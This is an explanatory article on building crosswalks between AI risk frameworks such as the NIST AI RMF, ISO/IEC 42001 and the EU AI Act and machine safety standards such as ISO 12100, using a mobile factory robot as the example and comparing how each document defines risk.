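# Mapping AI safety frameworks onto robot and industrial automation standards, and why the result differs by country

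## Robot safety standards, AI risk frameworks and the law

A company that puts artificial intelligence into a robot deals with two bodies of rules. Machine safety standards come from mechanical and electrical engineering and cover things like guards, emergency stops and the reliability of control circuits. AI risk frameworks are newer (the best known date from 2023) and cover how an organisation finds and manages the risks of its AI systems, which can range from physical injury to unfair decisions. Separate committees wrote the two, mostly for different readers, so companies that need both draw up tables, called mappings or crosswalks, that show how the elements of one document relate to those of the other.

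Standards are voluntary, and the legal effect of meeting one depends on the country. The same row of the mapping may therefore matter much more for a robot sold in Germany than for one sold in the United States.

A wheeled factory robot with an arm might carry parts from a store to the machines that need them, sharing the aisles with people on foot. One model, trained on images, uses a camera to detect people and slows the robot when somebody comes near. A second, called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs the robot's movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as treating control as next-token prediction, predicting the next small piece of an action much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. No engineer wrote out either model's behaviour line by line. The manufacturer also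 updates both models over a network, so the robot may behave differently from when it was tested.

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing robot regulation is poorly suited to machines like this, because high autonomy and continuous learning disrupt the usual ways of testing. They also acknowledge that researchers have studied robot safety for decades and that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term. The example robot is a fairly mild case, because it does not learn while it works and its behaviour changes only when it is updated. But even those updates cause trouble for rules that assume a machine doesn't change once it is finished.

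### Who writes what

Legislatures write laws, which bind the people they address. Machinery law tends to be broad and to lack the detail needed to build a robot. According to ProductIP, a compliance firm, Article 8 of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires machinery to meet the "essential health and safety requirements" in an annex. British law has similar requirements, including that a machine must suit its function and that people must be able to operate it without danger.

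Technical standards supply the methods and the numbers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, publish most of the relevant ones. Their members are national bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. A company may ignore a standard unless a law or a contract says otherwise, but doing so can be expensive because governments often attach advantages to compliance.

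A manufacturer that follows a standard on the British government's list of machinery standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take the product to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. The government can limit this presumption without changing the standard. In *Notice of Publication 0132/26* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade keeps the standard for household shredders and chippers on the list. But for machines that can spin faster than 300 revolutions a minute, the department does not accept that following the standard is enough to presume conformity with two of the legal requirements, one of which concerns ejected objects.

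A management system standard applies to an organisation and leaves the product alone. The standard with the number ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the interacting parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, together with the processes for reaching them. An auditor who checks a company against such a standard looks at who has responsibility, whether the company assessed its risks and what records it kept. The robot itself need never go on a test bench. Some management system standards contain only guidance, and according to ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* nobody can certify a company against those. (ISO's letters there have nothing to do with the types A, B and C of machine safety, which come up below.)

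A voluntary framework is looser still, offering organised advice without a certificate. The leading one for AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Congress ordered the work in a 2020 statute but did not require companies to use the result. Some AI developers also publish frontier AI frameworks, which are their own policies for testing their most capable models and for applying safeguards when a model reaches set capability levels.

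Several of these bodies can adopt the same standard, each adding its own prefix to the name. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which CEN approved without modification on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. That approval obliged the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, to adopt the text by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia's edition is SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The added prefixes don't change the content, and a European number does not by itself give a standard legal effect in the EU, which depends on further steps by the European Commission.

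### Types A, B and C

Machine safety standards form three tiers. Type A standards set out the basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. Each type B standard covers one aspect of safety or one type of protective device across many machines. Suva's *The universe of European standards for the safety of machinery* (2021), a fact sheet from the Swiss accident insurer, divides these into B1 standards for safety aspects and B2 standards for protective devices. Each type C standard covers one kind of machine.

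The tiers differ greatly in size. The British list has one type A entry, EN ISO 12100, which covers risk assessment and risk reduction. It has about a hundred type B entries, and the row numbers for type C go up to at least 622.

ISO 12100 gives the general procedure for finding the example robot's hazards, estimating the risks and reducing them. Several type B standards apply when a person steps into the robot's path. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, which are functions whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. It grades how reliably the control system performs each safety function, using a performance level (PL) from a to e. ISO 13855 covers where to put a protective device, given how fast a person or a hand can approach. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop.

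The obvious type C candidate is ISO 10218-1, which ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, uses to illustrate the type, but it does not fit the example robot perfectly. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves along three or more axes. The arm easily meets that definition, but ANSI describes these robots as large, heavy machines in fixed positions, and the example robot drives around. ISO 10218-1 also does not treat the robot as a complete machine.

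Where a type C standard departs from a type A or type B standard, the more specific type C standard takes precedence. According to the British department, following a type A standard alone does not ensure that a machine conforms to the law. The department also says that a type B standard brings the presumption of conformity only when a type C standard, or the manufacturer's own risk assessment, shows that its solution is adequate for the machine. A table that pairs an AI framework with ISO 12100 alone therefore covers only the most general tier. A team would do better to start from the type C standard and work towards the more general ones.

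The arrangement is complicated enough that ISO has a separate technical report on it, ISO/TR 22100-1. According to BSI, the British standards body, the report is for machine designers and the committees that write the standards. American practice is close to international practice. ANSI notes that the US B11 series of machine safety standards also uses the A-B-C structure.

### The AI documents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and belongs to no particular industry. It has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of the organisation. "Map" covers the setting: what the system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong, and whether to go ahead at all. "Measure" is testing and monitoring, and "manage" is deciding what to do about the risks that turn up. (The "map" function has no connection with mapping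 one document onto another.)

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each function into numbered categories and subcategories, but warns that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. Measure 2.6 is probably the closest entry to machine safety. Under it, an organisation demonstrates that its system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. A machine safety engineer would recognise these criteria but would also want to know how many failures per hour are acceptable. Measure 2.6 gives no figure because each organisation sets its own tolerance.

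The framework is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now use as a name for AI in general. The draft keeps the names of the four functions, but mappings that cite subcategories by number will need checking. Govern 3, on workforce diversity, looks like an obvious candidate for removal. A planned version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure may matter more for robots and industrial plant. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for it.

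ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and IEC (2023) calls it the world's first AI management system standard. A company that follows it must decide which AI risks it will accept, assess and treat the others, and assess how its systems affect individuals and societies. It must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies including or leaving out each one. Outside auditors can certify that the company meets these requirements. A certificate would be useful evidence about a robot manufacturer's procedures, but not about how soon its robot slows down when a person appears.

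ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is advisory and contains no requirements to certify against. It follows ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management for any organisation, clause by clause, and adds material on AI to some of the clauses. For the principle that risk management should be structured and comprehensive, the entry is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." It adds much more to the principle that risk management should keep up with change, partly because some AI systems continue to learn and adapt during use.

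The EU AI Act is the only law of the four. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include certain AI safety components of products. In EU law, a safety component is a part that performs a safety function and whose failure endangers people. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply before December 2027. The Act applies in addition to the machinery rules, and Perlo and colleagues complain that the overlap "creates confusing and tangled requirements" for robots.

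### Why companies want a mapping

The simplest reason to map the frameworks onto the standards is to avoid repeating work. Suppose the manufacturer tests the camera model on people who are crouching, carrying a large box, or standing half behind a pillar. The engineer who assesses the machine's risks needs the results. So do the ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, as evidence that the company assessed its AI risks, and whoever reports against Measure 2.6. Without a mapping, three departments may each commission the tests, or none may, because each assumes another department did.

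ISO designs its management system standards to make this sort of reuse easy. They share a structure, clause numbers and much of their text, so a company can run one integrated system for quality, security and AI. Machine safety standards do not have that structure, so someone has to work out each correspondence by reading both texts.

Mappings also expose gaps, which appear as empty cells. The robot's camera films employees all day, and the NIST framework covers privacy in Measure 2.10, but the team will find no match in its machine safety documents because ISO 12100 is about injury. Conversely, ISO 13855 details how far a protective device must be from the hazard, and the NIST framework has no equally detailed counterpart. *EU AI Act, NIST RMF and ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison from the training company EC-Council, cautions that users may have to map the framework to their own sector's regulations.

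*Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), by the American standards committee INCITS/AI, uses a table to match functions in the NIST framework to clauses in ISO/IEC 23894. It matches the "govern" function to several clauses, including those on leadership and commitment, integration, and allocating resources. The clause on understanding the organisation and its context appears under both "govern" and "map". The table helps readers find related passages but doesn't indicate whether they are equivalent or only touch on the same topic.

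NIST (2023) describes alignment with international standards as a top priority, and NIST keeps a public list of crosswalks to its framework. In mid-2026, its *Crosswalk Documents* page had a dozen entries, which covered several ISO/IEC standards on AI and guidance from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. None concerned a machine or robot safety standard, so a robot manufacturer that needs such a crosswalk will not find one there and will have to build its own. NIST also states that listing a crosswalk is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

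### Questions about the example robot

Before the compliance team can fill in such a table, it has to settle some things about the machine:

- Which type C standard covers a robot that is both a vehicle and an arm?
- Who is the manufacturer, if one company builds the base, another the arm, and a third trains the models?
- Is slowing down for people a safety function? If it is, what performance level does it need, and can anyone show that a trained model reaches it?
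- Does the vision-language-action model need the same proof, if some other part of the robot limits its speed and force?
- Does "risk" mean the same in the machine's risk assessment as in the company's AI risk register?
- Does a worker with an emergency stop button count as human oversight of an AI system?
- When a new version of either model arrives over the network, does somebody have to assess the robot again?
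- Who must show that an intruder cannot tamper with the models or the updates?
- Is the person-detecting model a safety component under EU law, and does that make it a high-risk AI system?
- May the manufacturer declare for itself that the robot meets the rules, or must an outside body examine it?
- Which of these answers change when the same robot goes to a factory in Ohio, Ontario, Birmingham, Shenzhen, Nagoya or Ulsan?

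## What a mapping claims and how one is built

Each row of a mapping claims that two passages are related, but many mappings don't specify how. A row that pairs a robot's emergency stop with an outcome in the NIST framework could mean that the two are equivalent, that having one helps to achieve the other, or only that anyone reading about one should also look at the other. A manufacturer that assumes the two are equivalent when the row is only a cross-reference may skip work it still has to do.

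Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), set out NIST's method for making the claim explicit. Their report is about cybersecurity and privacy, and outsiders who submit mappings in those fields to NIST's online catalogue have to follow it. Scarfone and colleagues expect the method to work for other kinds of information, but their examples all come from security and privacy, so a team that applies it to robots is going beyond what the report demonstrates. The method covers requirements in ordinary prose, which people have to interpret, but not things like software settings, which a machine can apply without interpretation.

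### Use case, style, evaluation

People who make a mapping first write down its purpose. Scarfone and colleagues list five things to record: who will use the mapping, why they would want it, which types of concept it relates, in which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it is. They use "concept" for any unit that a mapping can pair, such as a requirement, an outcome or a role. One sentence is often enough. For the example robot, it might be: "Compliance engineers need to know which safety functions of the robot help the company achieve which outcomes of the NIST framework."

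As that sentence implies, the mapping runs from the robot to the framework, so it is not a guide to what the framework contributes to machine safety. It also pairs functions of a machine with outcomes for an organisation, so exact equivalents will be rare.

The team also has to choose a level of detail. The NIST framework has four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A table of the four functions is quick to make but too coarse to be much use to an engineer, while checking all 72 subcategories against every clause of a robot standard could take thousands of comparisons. Scarfone and colleagues advise against going to the lowest level just because it is possible, and they recommend recording the strongest direct relationships. This makes it harder for a company to use the mapping to find gaps, because an empty cell may mean that the other document doesn't cover the subject or that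 the mappers left out a weak connection. Readers can't tell which unless the mappers noted how exhaustive they were.

Next, the mappers choose a relationship style, a fixed vocabulary for describing how two concepts relate. Then they evaluate the pairs one at a time and write down a reason for each. Scarfone and colleagues suggest starting with a representative sample and having other experts review it, because otherwise one person's habits can affect the whole table. They also suggest evaluating pairs in both directions, even if the mapping needs only one, because this sometimes reveals relationships the mappers had missed.

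### Four relationship styles

In IR 8477, a concept crosswalk is the simplest kind of mapping, though people often use "crosswalk" for any mapping. It records only that two concepts are related, so readers have only the use case to help them interpret its rows. It suits first drafts and pointers to further reading.

A supportive relationship mapping records how one concept helps to achieve another. The options are "supports", "is supported by", "identical" (the same words), "equivalent" (the same meaning in different words), "contrary" (each contains something that contradicts the other) and "no relationship". "Supports" is very broad. It applies whether A achieves B alone or only together with other things, and whether it achieves all of B or a small part. Mappers can narrow it by adding one of three properties:

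- "Example of" means that A is one way of achieving B, but a company could achieve B without it. A fence is one way of keeping people away from a moving arm.
- "Integral to" means that A is a component of B, and that B is impossible without it. Estimating risks is integral to a risk assessment.
- "Precedes" means that A is a prerequisite for B but not a part of it. Installing an emergency stop precedes testing it.

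A set theory relationship mapping compares what two concepts contain. Concept A is a "subset of" concept B if B contains everything in A and more, and a "superset of" B if the reverse is true. The two are "equal" if their content is the same, even if the wording differs. They "intersect" if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and they have "no relationship" if they don't overlap.

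In this style mappers also have to give a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the words), semantic (comparing the meanings) or functional (comparing the results of carrying them out). The choice of rationale can change the answer, as Scarfone and colleagues show with two nearly identical outcomes on managing identities and credentials, one from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and one from its Privacy Framework. The first applies to "users" and the second to "individuals". Syntactically the two only intersect, because each contains a word that the other lacks. Semantically they are equal if the two words refer to the same people, but if "users" is the narrower term, the first outcome is a subset of the second.

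A structural relationship mapping records the hierarchy inside a document as parent-child pairs. For instance, Manage 2.4 in the NIST framework is a child of Manage 2. This is the most objective of the four styles, but it doesn't show whether the child is necessary for the parent, and it helps little in comparing a robot standard with an AI framework.

### Coding the emergency stop

Manage 2.4 is the NIST framework's outcome on switching AI off. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for people to have, and to understand, the responsibility for doing so. On the robot, the obvious partner is the emergency stop, a button that halts dangerous movement when somebody presses it. A mapper could code the pair in either of these ways:

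| Style | From | Relationship | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Emergency stop | Supports (example of) | Manage 2.4 |
| Set theory | Emergency stop | Intersects with (functional) | Manage 2.4 |

"Example of" is the right property for the supportive row. The button is one way to disengage a misbehaving model, but the manufacturer could also disable the model remotely or restore the previous version, so the button is neither integral to Manage 2.4 nor a prerequisite for it.

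The "supports" label in the table doesn't show how much of Manage 2.4 the button leaves undone. Suppose engineers reading the logs discover that the camera model misses people in dark overalls. The robots are parked and nobody is in danger, so there is no reason to press the button. Manage 2.4 still applies, because somebody needs the means and the authority to withdraw that version of the model from every robot that has it. A compliance officer who ticks off Manage 2.4 after seeing "supports" would miss this.

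The set theory coding at least shows that each concept covers something the other doesn't. The emergency stop also covers occasions that have nothing to do with AI, such as when a worker presses the button because a crate is sliding off the robot while both models work perfectly. But "intersects with" is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which concept helps to achieve the other. It also doesn't show the size of the overlap, since two concepts that share nearly everything get the same label as two that share very little.

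Both codings depend on an unstated decision about what "AI system" means. The button deactivates the system if the term means the whole robot, but may not if it means only the software model, which can go on processing camera images while the wheels stand still. A mapper who reads the term in the narrow sense could defend "no relationship" on semantic grounds.

NIST's online catalogue has an optional score for the strength of a relationship, but it probably doesn't solve the problem of size. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as subjective and prescribes no method for calculating it. The score is meant for similar kinds of document, and mappers are supposed to enter "N/A" when the two differ greatly in their level of abstraction, as a button and an organisational outcome probably do.

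The supportive style looks like the better choice for mapping between robot standards and AI frameworks. Scarfone and colleagues recommend set theory where most pairs are equal or one contains the other, and "intersects with" is fairly rare. Between a robot standard and an AI framework, "intersects with" would be very common. It is also the only overlapping relation that can't be translated automatically into the supportive style. "Subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)", "superset of" becomes "is supported by (integral to)", and "equal" becomes "equivalent", but an expert has to review every "intersects with" pair again.

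Whichever style the team picks, the written reason matters more than the code. For this pair, the reason could read: "It lets anyone nearby stop the robot if a model misbehaves. It does not withdraw a faulty model from other robots or make anyone responsible for doing so." The compliance officer can see from the second sentence what is left to do.

### NIST's published crosswalks

The crosswalks that NIST lists for its AI framework mostly lack such reasons. Three of them concern ISO/IEC standards that a robot manufacturer might use, and they treat Manage 2.4 very differently:

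| ISO/IEC standard | Level of detail | Text that the mappers used | Entries for Manage 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42001, AI management systems | Each subcategory | Final draft | Four, two of them on documentation |
| 23894, AI risk management | Four functions | 2023 edition | No separate entry; "manage" as a whole has several clauses, including risk treatment |
| 42005, AI impact assessment | 19 categories | Draft | No separate entry; Manage 2 is empty |

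All three are concept crosswalks in the sense of IR 8477. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, according to NIST. It is the most detailed of the three, but its detail can mislead. The four entries for Manage 2.4 concern the intended use of the system, documentation and information for users, technical documentation, and processes for responsible design and development. None of these titles mentions switching a system off. The guidance under each heading may justify the match (instructions for users could well explain how to disengage a system), but a reader has to open the standard to check.

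The crosswalk that NIST hosts also contains small mistakes. Govern 5.2 appears twice, with the same wording but different matches. Item B.2.2 is "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another, and B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in one place and "Management review inputs" in another. A careful reader can usually work out what the mappers meant, but software that reads the table by item number would go to the wrong passage.

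NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* leaves eight of the framework's 19 categories without a match, including all four under "manage". That seems reasonable, because an impact assessment may identify the harm a robot could do, but preventing that harm is a separate job. A company can learn from these blanks that even a thorough impact assessment won't give it a way to turn the robot off.

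According to a note at the end of the INCITS/AI crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, clause 6.2 of that standard, on communication and consultation, does not map to any part of the NIST framework. This is odd, because one of the framework's categories, Govern 5, covers engaging the people an AI system involves or affects. A mapping at the level of categories would probably have paired the two.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act match individual controls but neglect deeper differences in each document's legal status, whom it governs and how it defines risk. These differences are larger with robot standards, which govern a product as well as an organisation's conduct.

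### Direction, chains and new editions

Mappings have a direction, even when the table looks symmetrical. An emergency stop helps a company achieve Manage 2.4, but a company could achieve Manage 2.4 in full with a remote switch for its models and clear instructions on who may use it. Its robot would still have no emergency stop, so the row doesn't hold in reverse. The same is true of whole documents. In the INCITS/AI crosswalk, every function of the NIST framework has counterparts in ISO/IEC 23894, but clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 23894 has no counterpart in the framework.

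Chaining two mappings can produce a false match, because each may relate to a different part of the item they share. Suppose one table relates a robot's emergency stop to Manage 2.4, and another relates Manage 2.4 to technical documentation in ISO/IEC 42001. Chaining them would relate the emergency stop to technical documentation, but installing an emergency stop does not document anything. The emergency stop overlaps with the part of Manage 2.4 about mechanisms, and the documentation presumably relates to some other part, such as people understanding their responsibilities.

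"Intersects with" does not carry over from one pair of sets to the next. The set {1, 2} intersects with {2, 3}, and {2, 3} intersects with {3, 4}, but {1, 2} and {3, 4} have nothing in common. "Equal" and "subset of" do carry over in mathematics. In a mapping, they carry over only if the teams behind both tables used the same rationale and interpreted the middle document the same way, which teams with different use cases may not have done.

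NIST's catalogue has a tool that generates such chains, but Keller and colleagues say the results are neither verified nor authoritative. They warn that even when every relationship in a chain is "equal", implementing one element does not imply compliance with the other. They recommend using chains to narrow a search. In their example, someone comparing two NIST security documents follows one requirement through a third document and finds four candidates to read instead of the whole framework.

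Mappings can go out of date when a new edition appears, because they refer to items by number. When NIST replaced version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework with version 2.0, the outcome on managing identities and credentials moved from PR.AC-1 to PR.AA-01. Keller and colleagues print the new wording under a variant of the old label. A mapping to a draft can go out of date even sooner, because clauses may change before publication. NIST based its first crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 on the final draft and now marks that crosswalk as superseded.

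The revision of the NIST AI framework could affect some of the three crosswalks more than others. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 cites only the four functions, which the draft keeps, so it may remain valid largely because it has so little detail. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is at greater risk. If NIST drops Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, it has to decide what to do with Govern 3.2, which covers roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI systems and is important for a robot that works among people. If NIST renumbers the later categories to close the gap, every row that cites them will point to the wrong outcome, with no visible sign of the error. A team can limit the damage by recording the edition of both documents beside each row.

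### How far mappers agree

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often people agree when they code the same pairs of clauses using the relationships in IR 8477. No one seems to have tested people or language models on mapping AI frameworks to machine safety standards either, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, by Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute, comes closest. It compares the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents under 15 headings, such as data quality and transparency. Five open-weight language models scored the similarity of each pair under each heading from 0 to 5, and three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by an average of between one and two points, which is a large difference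 on this scale.

Semitsu and colleagues describe the agreement among the three researchers as high, but in their data the standard deviation was above one point in eight of the 30 comparisons. On security throughout the AI lifecycle, the three gave one pair scores of 0, 2 and 3, so one expert saw almost no similarity where another saw partial agreement. All three had read the same machine-written summaries before scoring, which should have made agreement easier.

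Agreement is moderate even when people only have to sort requirements into a few categories. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 87 requirements. Four raters then decided whether each one mainly addressed an AI-specific risk, a process or documentation. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 overall and 0.61 for the AI-risk category, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One pair of raters reached only 0.46 in the AI-risk category. The raters were all AI specialists from the same institution, and they had practised together on a sample until they agreed well enough to go on. A robot safety engineer and an AI governance officer would probably agree less at first.

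Lawyers agree with one another about as much on a harder question. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rated how likely it was that descriptions of AI systems complied with articles of the AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic. Two of the experts had strong biases in opposite directions, and leaving them out raised the figure to 0.786. A company that relies on a single mapper cannot tell whether that person has a similar bias.

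Language models can compare requirements well once someone has paired the relevant passages. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RegDivergence-101*, collected 101 pairs of American and European requirements for drug development and labelled each pair as agreement, divergence or silence by one regulator. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.85, although neither had formal credentials in regulatory affairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, labelled 84% of the pairs correctly, at a total cost of about ten cents. But it didn't have to find the pairs or search all of a regulator's guidance to establish that the regulator was silent, as a team does when it leaves a cell in a mapping empty.

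Finding the pairs is harder. Schroeder (2026), in *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts*, tested whether software could reproduce an expert mapping from NIST's catalogue between security rules for the North American electric grid and the Cybersecurity Framework. The data consisted of 198 matches by experts and 198 artificial non-matches. A language model first wrote out the reasoning behind each requirement, and a conventional classifier then used this along with other measures of similarity. Adding the reasoning raised the F1 score from 0.74 to 0.79. (F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of real matches that the software finds, and 1 is perfect.)

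That score would fall sharply in real use, because half of the test pairs were genuine matches and in practice hardly any are. Comparing 72 subcategories with a standard of 100 clauses produces 7,200 pairs. If 200 of them were real matches and the software made errors at the rate that an F1 of 0.79 suggests, it would find about 160 of the 200 and also propose nearly 1,500 false matches. The software might do better than this, since Schroeder deliberately chose many non-matches that looked like matches. Some of those non-matches may have been real relationships that the experts left out, as mappings are rarely exhaustive.

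*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) distinguishes between a passage that is relevant to a requirement and one that is sufficient to meet it, which a bare crosswalk does not do. Saha and Shukla's system searched the written policies of two organisations for evidence on 1,007 NIST security controls and classed each control as fully, partly or not covered. Against expert assessments, its F1 scores were 88.5% for one organisation and 82.3% for the other. This six-point gap suggests that a manufacturer should check such a tool on its own documents before relying on it. Semitsu, Wu and Schroeder tested small or open-weight models, so the best current models would probably score higher, but finding out by how much would require running the test on them.

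Most mappings never go through such a test. Farinha (2026) is unusually open about this in *AppSec Core*, which links a model of software security to 31 standards, laws and other sources. One person made all the decisions, and in the largest group of sources, about half of the rows inherited their match from a parent item or a section. No independent expert has reviewed the result, and Farinha acknowledges that another curator might decide differently. A robot manufacturer could do better with little extra effort by having a safety engineer and an AI specialist map the same 50 rows separately and compare the results before they map the rest.

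## What each side means by risk

The machine safety standard ISO 12100 and the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 define risk differently, and a "risk assessment" that satisfies one can leave out much of what the other requires. Two careful mappers might still agree at once that the terms match, mainly because the words are the same. A team is likely to fill in the rows on risk first, because machine safety standards and AI frameworks both use the word constantly.

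### Risk in ISO 12100

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means physical injury or damage to health. The standard does not deal with damage to domestic animals, property or the environment. If the example robot drives into a rack and ruins a pallet of gearboxes without injuring anyone, the loss doesn't count as harm.

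The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still the published version, but a revision is well advanced. ISO's draft (2025) keeps the definition of risk word for word and adds material on AI, remote software updates and cyberattacks. A third draft, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026.

The designer works through a loop of five steps. The first is to set the limits of the machine: who uses it, where, for how long, and how people might predictably misuse it. For the example robot, the limits have to allow for visitors who have never seen it and workers who step in front of it to make it stop. In the 2025 draft, ISO also includes limitations on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train the system. If all the training images came from one brightly lit factory, the designer should record that in this step.

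The second step is to identify hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including when it malfunctions. The draft's list of causes of malfunction now includes "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI. That entry fits a robot that keeps learning at work, but the example robot does not. If its camera model fails to detect a person, the closest entry is probably "design error or deficiency", which ISO illustrates with software errors.

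In the third step, the designer estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the harm. Severity can range from a slight injury to death, and the designer has to consider the worst harm that could realistically occur, even if it is improbable. Probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose the robot could crush a worker against a rack. The injury could be permanent, exposure is frequent because people walk the aisles all day, and the chance of getting out of the way depends on the robot's speed and the width of the aisle. These estimates are usually rough, and ISO advises putting effort into reducing risks rather than estimating them precisely. It also warns against treating an absence of accidents as a sign of low risk, which is relevant to a new kind of robot with no accident history.

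Fourth, the designer decides whether the risk needs to be lower. If it does, the fifth step is to reduce it, in a fixed order:

1. Inherently safe design changes the machine itself. The designer could make the robot lighter or slower, so that a collision does less harm.
2. Safeguards are guards and protective devices, such as equipment that detects people. Complementary measures like the emergency stop also belong to this step.
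3. Information for use covers warnings, instructions and recommended training for whatever risk remains.

After each step, the designer checks whether the risk is tolerable and whether the new measure has created another hazard. For example, a robot that brakes hard when it detects a person may throw its load at them.

The person-detecting model is a safeguard, so the designer should first find out how far a lower speed would reduce the risk without it. The order also means that a warning in the manual that the robot sometimes misses people in dark overalls cannot replace a better detector or a slower robot.

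### Risk in the AI documents

ISO 31000, the general risk management guideline, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Risk, Hazard and Harm*, a post on a quality management blog, lists this definition directly below the harm-based one. ISO's management system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, use the shorter "effect of uncertainty". *Risk*, a glossary page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), gives the shorter version and notes that an effect can be positive or negative.

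Under ISO 31000, a risk need not involve harm to anyone. A manufacturer's uncertainty about whether an update will make deliveries 5% or 15% faster is such a risk, but it does not belong in an ISO 12100 assessment. The chance of a worker breaking a foot is a risk under both standards, but it enters the ISO 31000 assessment through its effect on the organisation's objectives, which presumably include not injuring people.

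ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000. In the crosswalk by INCITS/AI, its subclauses on identifying risks begin with "assets and their value", followed by the sources of risk. The assets can belong to the organisation, individuals or society, so they can include both a worker's health and the company's reputation.

Version 1.0 of the NIST framework defines risk by an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This resembles the definition in ISO 12100, but the consequences can be good or bad, as in ISO 31000. The harms it covers include harm to people (including their civil liberties), organisations and ecosystems.

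The EU AI Act's definition of risk is much closer to the one used in machine safety. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is almost exactly ISO's wording. Prinzie's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems* points out that Article 9 requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. The Act's order for reducing these risks is also familiar from machine safety: design first, then control measures for risks that design cannot eliminate, and then information and training.

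A draft European standard, prEN 18228, is meant to supply the detail for Article 9. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission. It could still change because the German consultation runs until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

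CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the consultation text, describes its own basis as "product-safety-focused risk management". Its definition of a "risk management file" comes from the standard for medical devices. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. CEN-CENELEC also states that the document is not for managing the risks that organisations face, which puts it at odds with ISO/IEC 42001 as well as ISO 31000. The main division over the meaning of "risk" therefore runs through the AI documents themselves:

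| Document | What risk combines or describes | Who or what it protects | Do fundamental rights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Probability and severity of harm | People's health and physical safety | No |
| ISO 31000 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organisation's objectives | Only if they are among the objectives |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | As in ISO 31000 | Assets of organisations, individuals and society | They can |
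| NIST framework 1.0 | Probability and magnitude of good or bad consequences | People, organisations and ecosystems | Yes, as civil liberties and rights |
| AI Act, Articles 3 and 9 | Probability and severity of harm | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes |
| prEN 18228 | Probability and severity of harm | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes |

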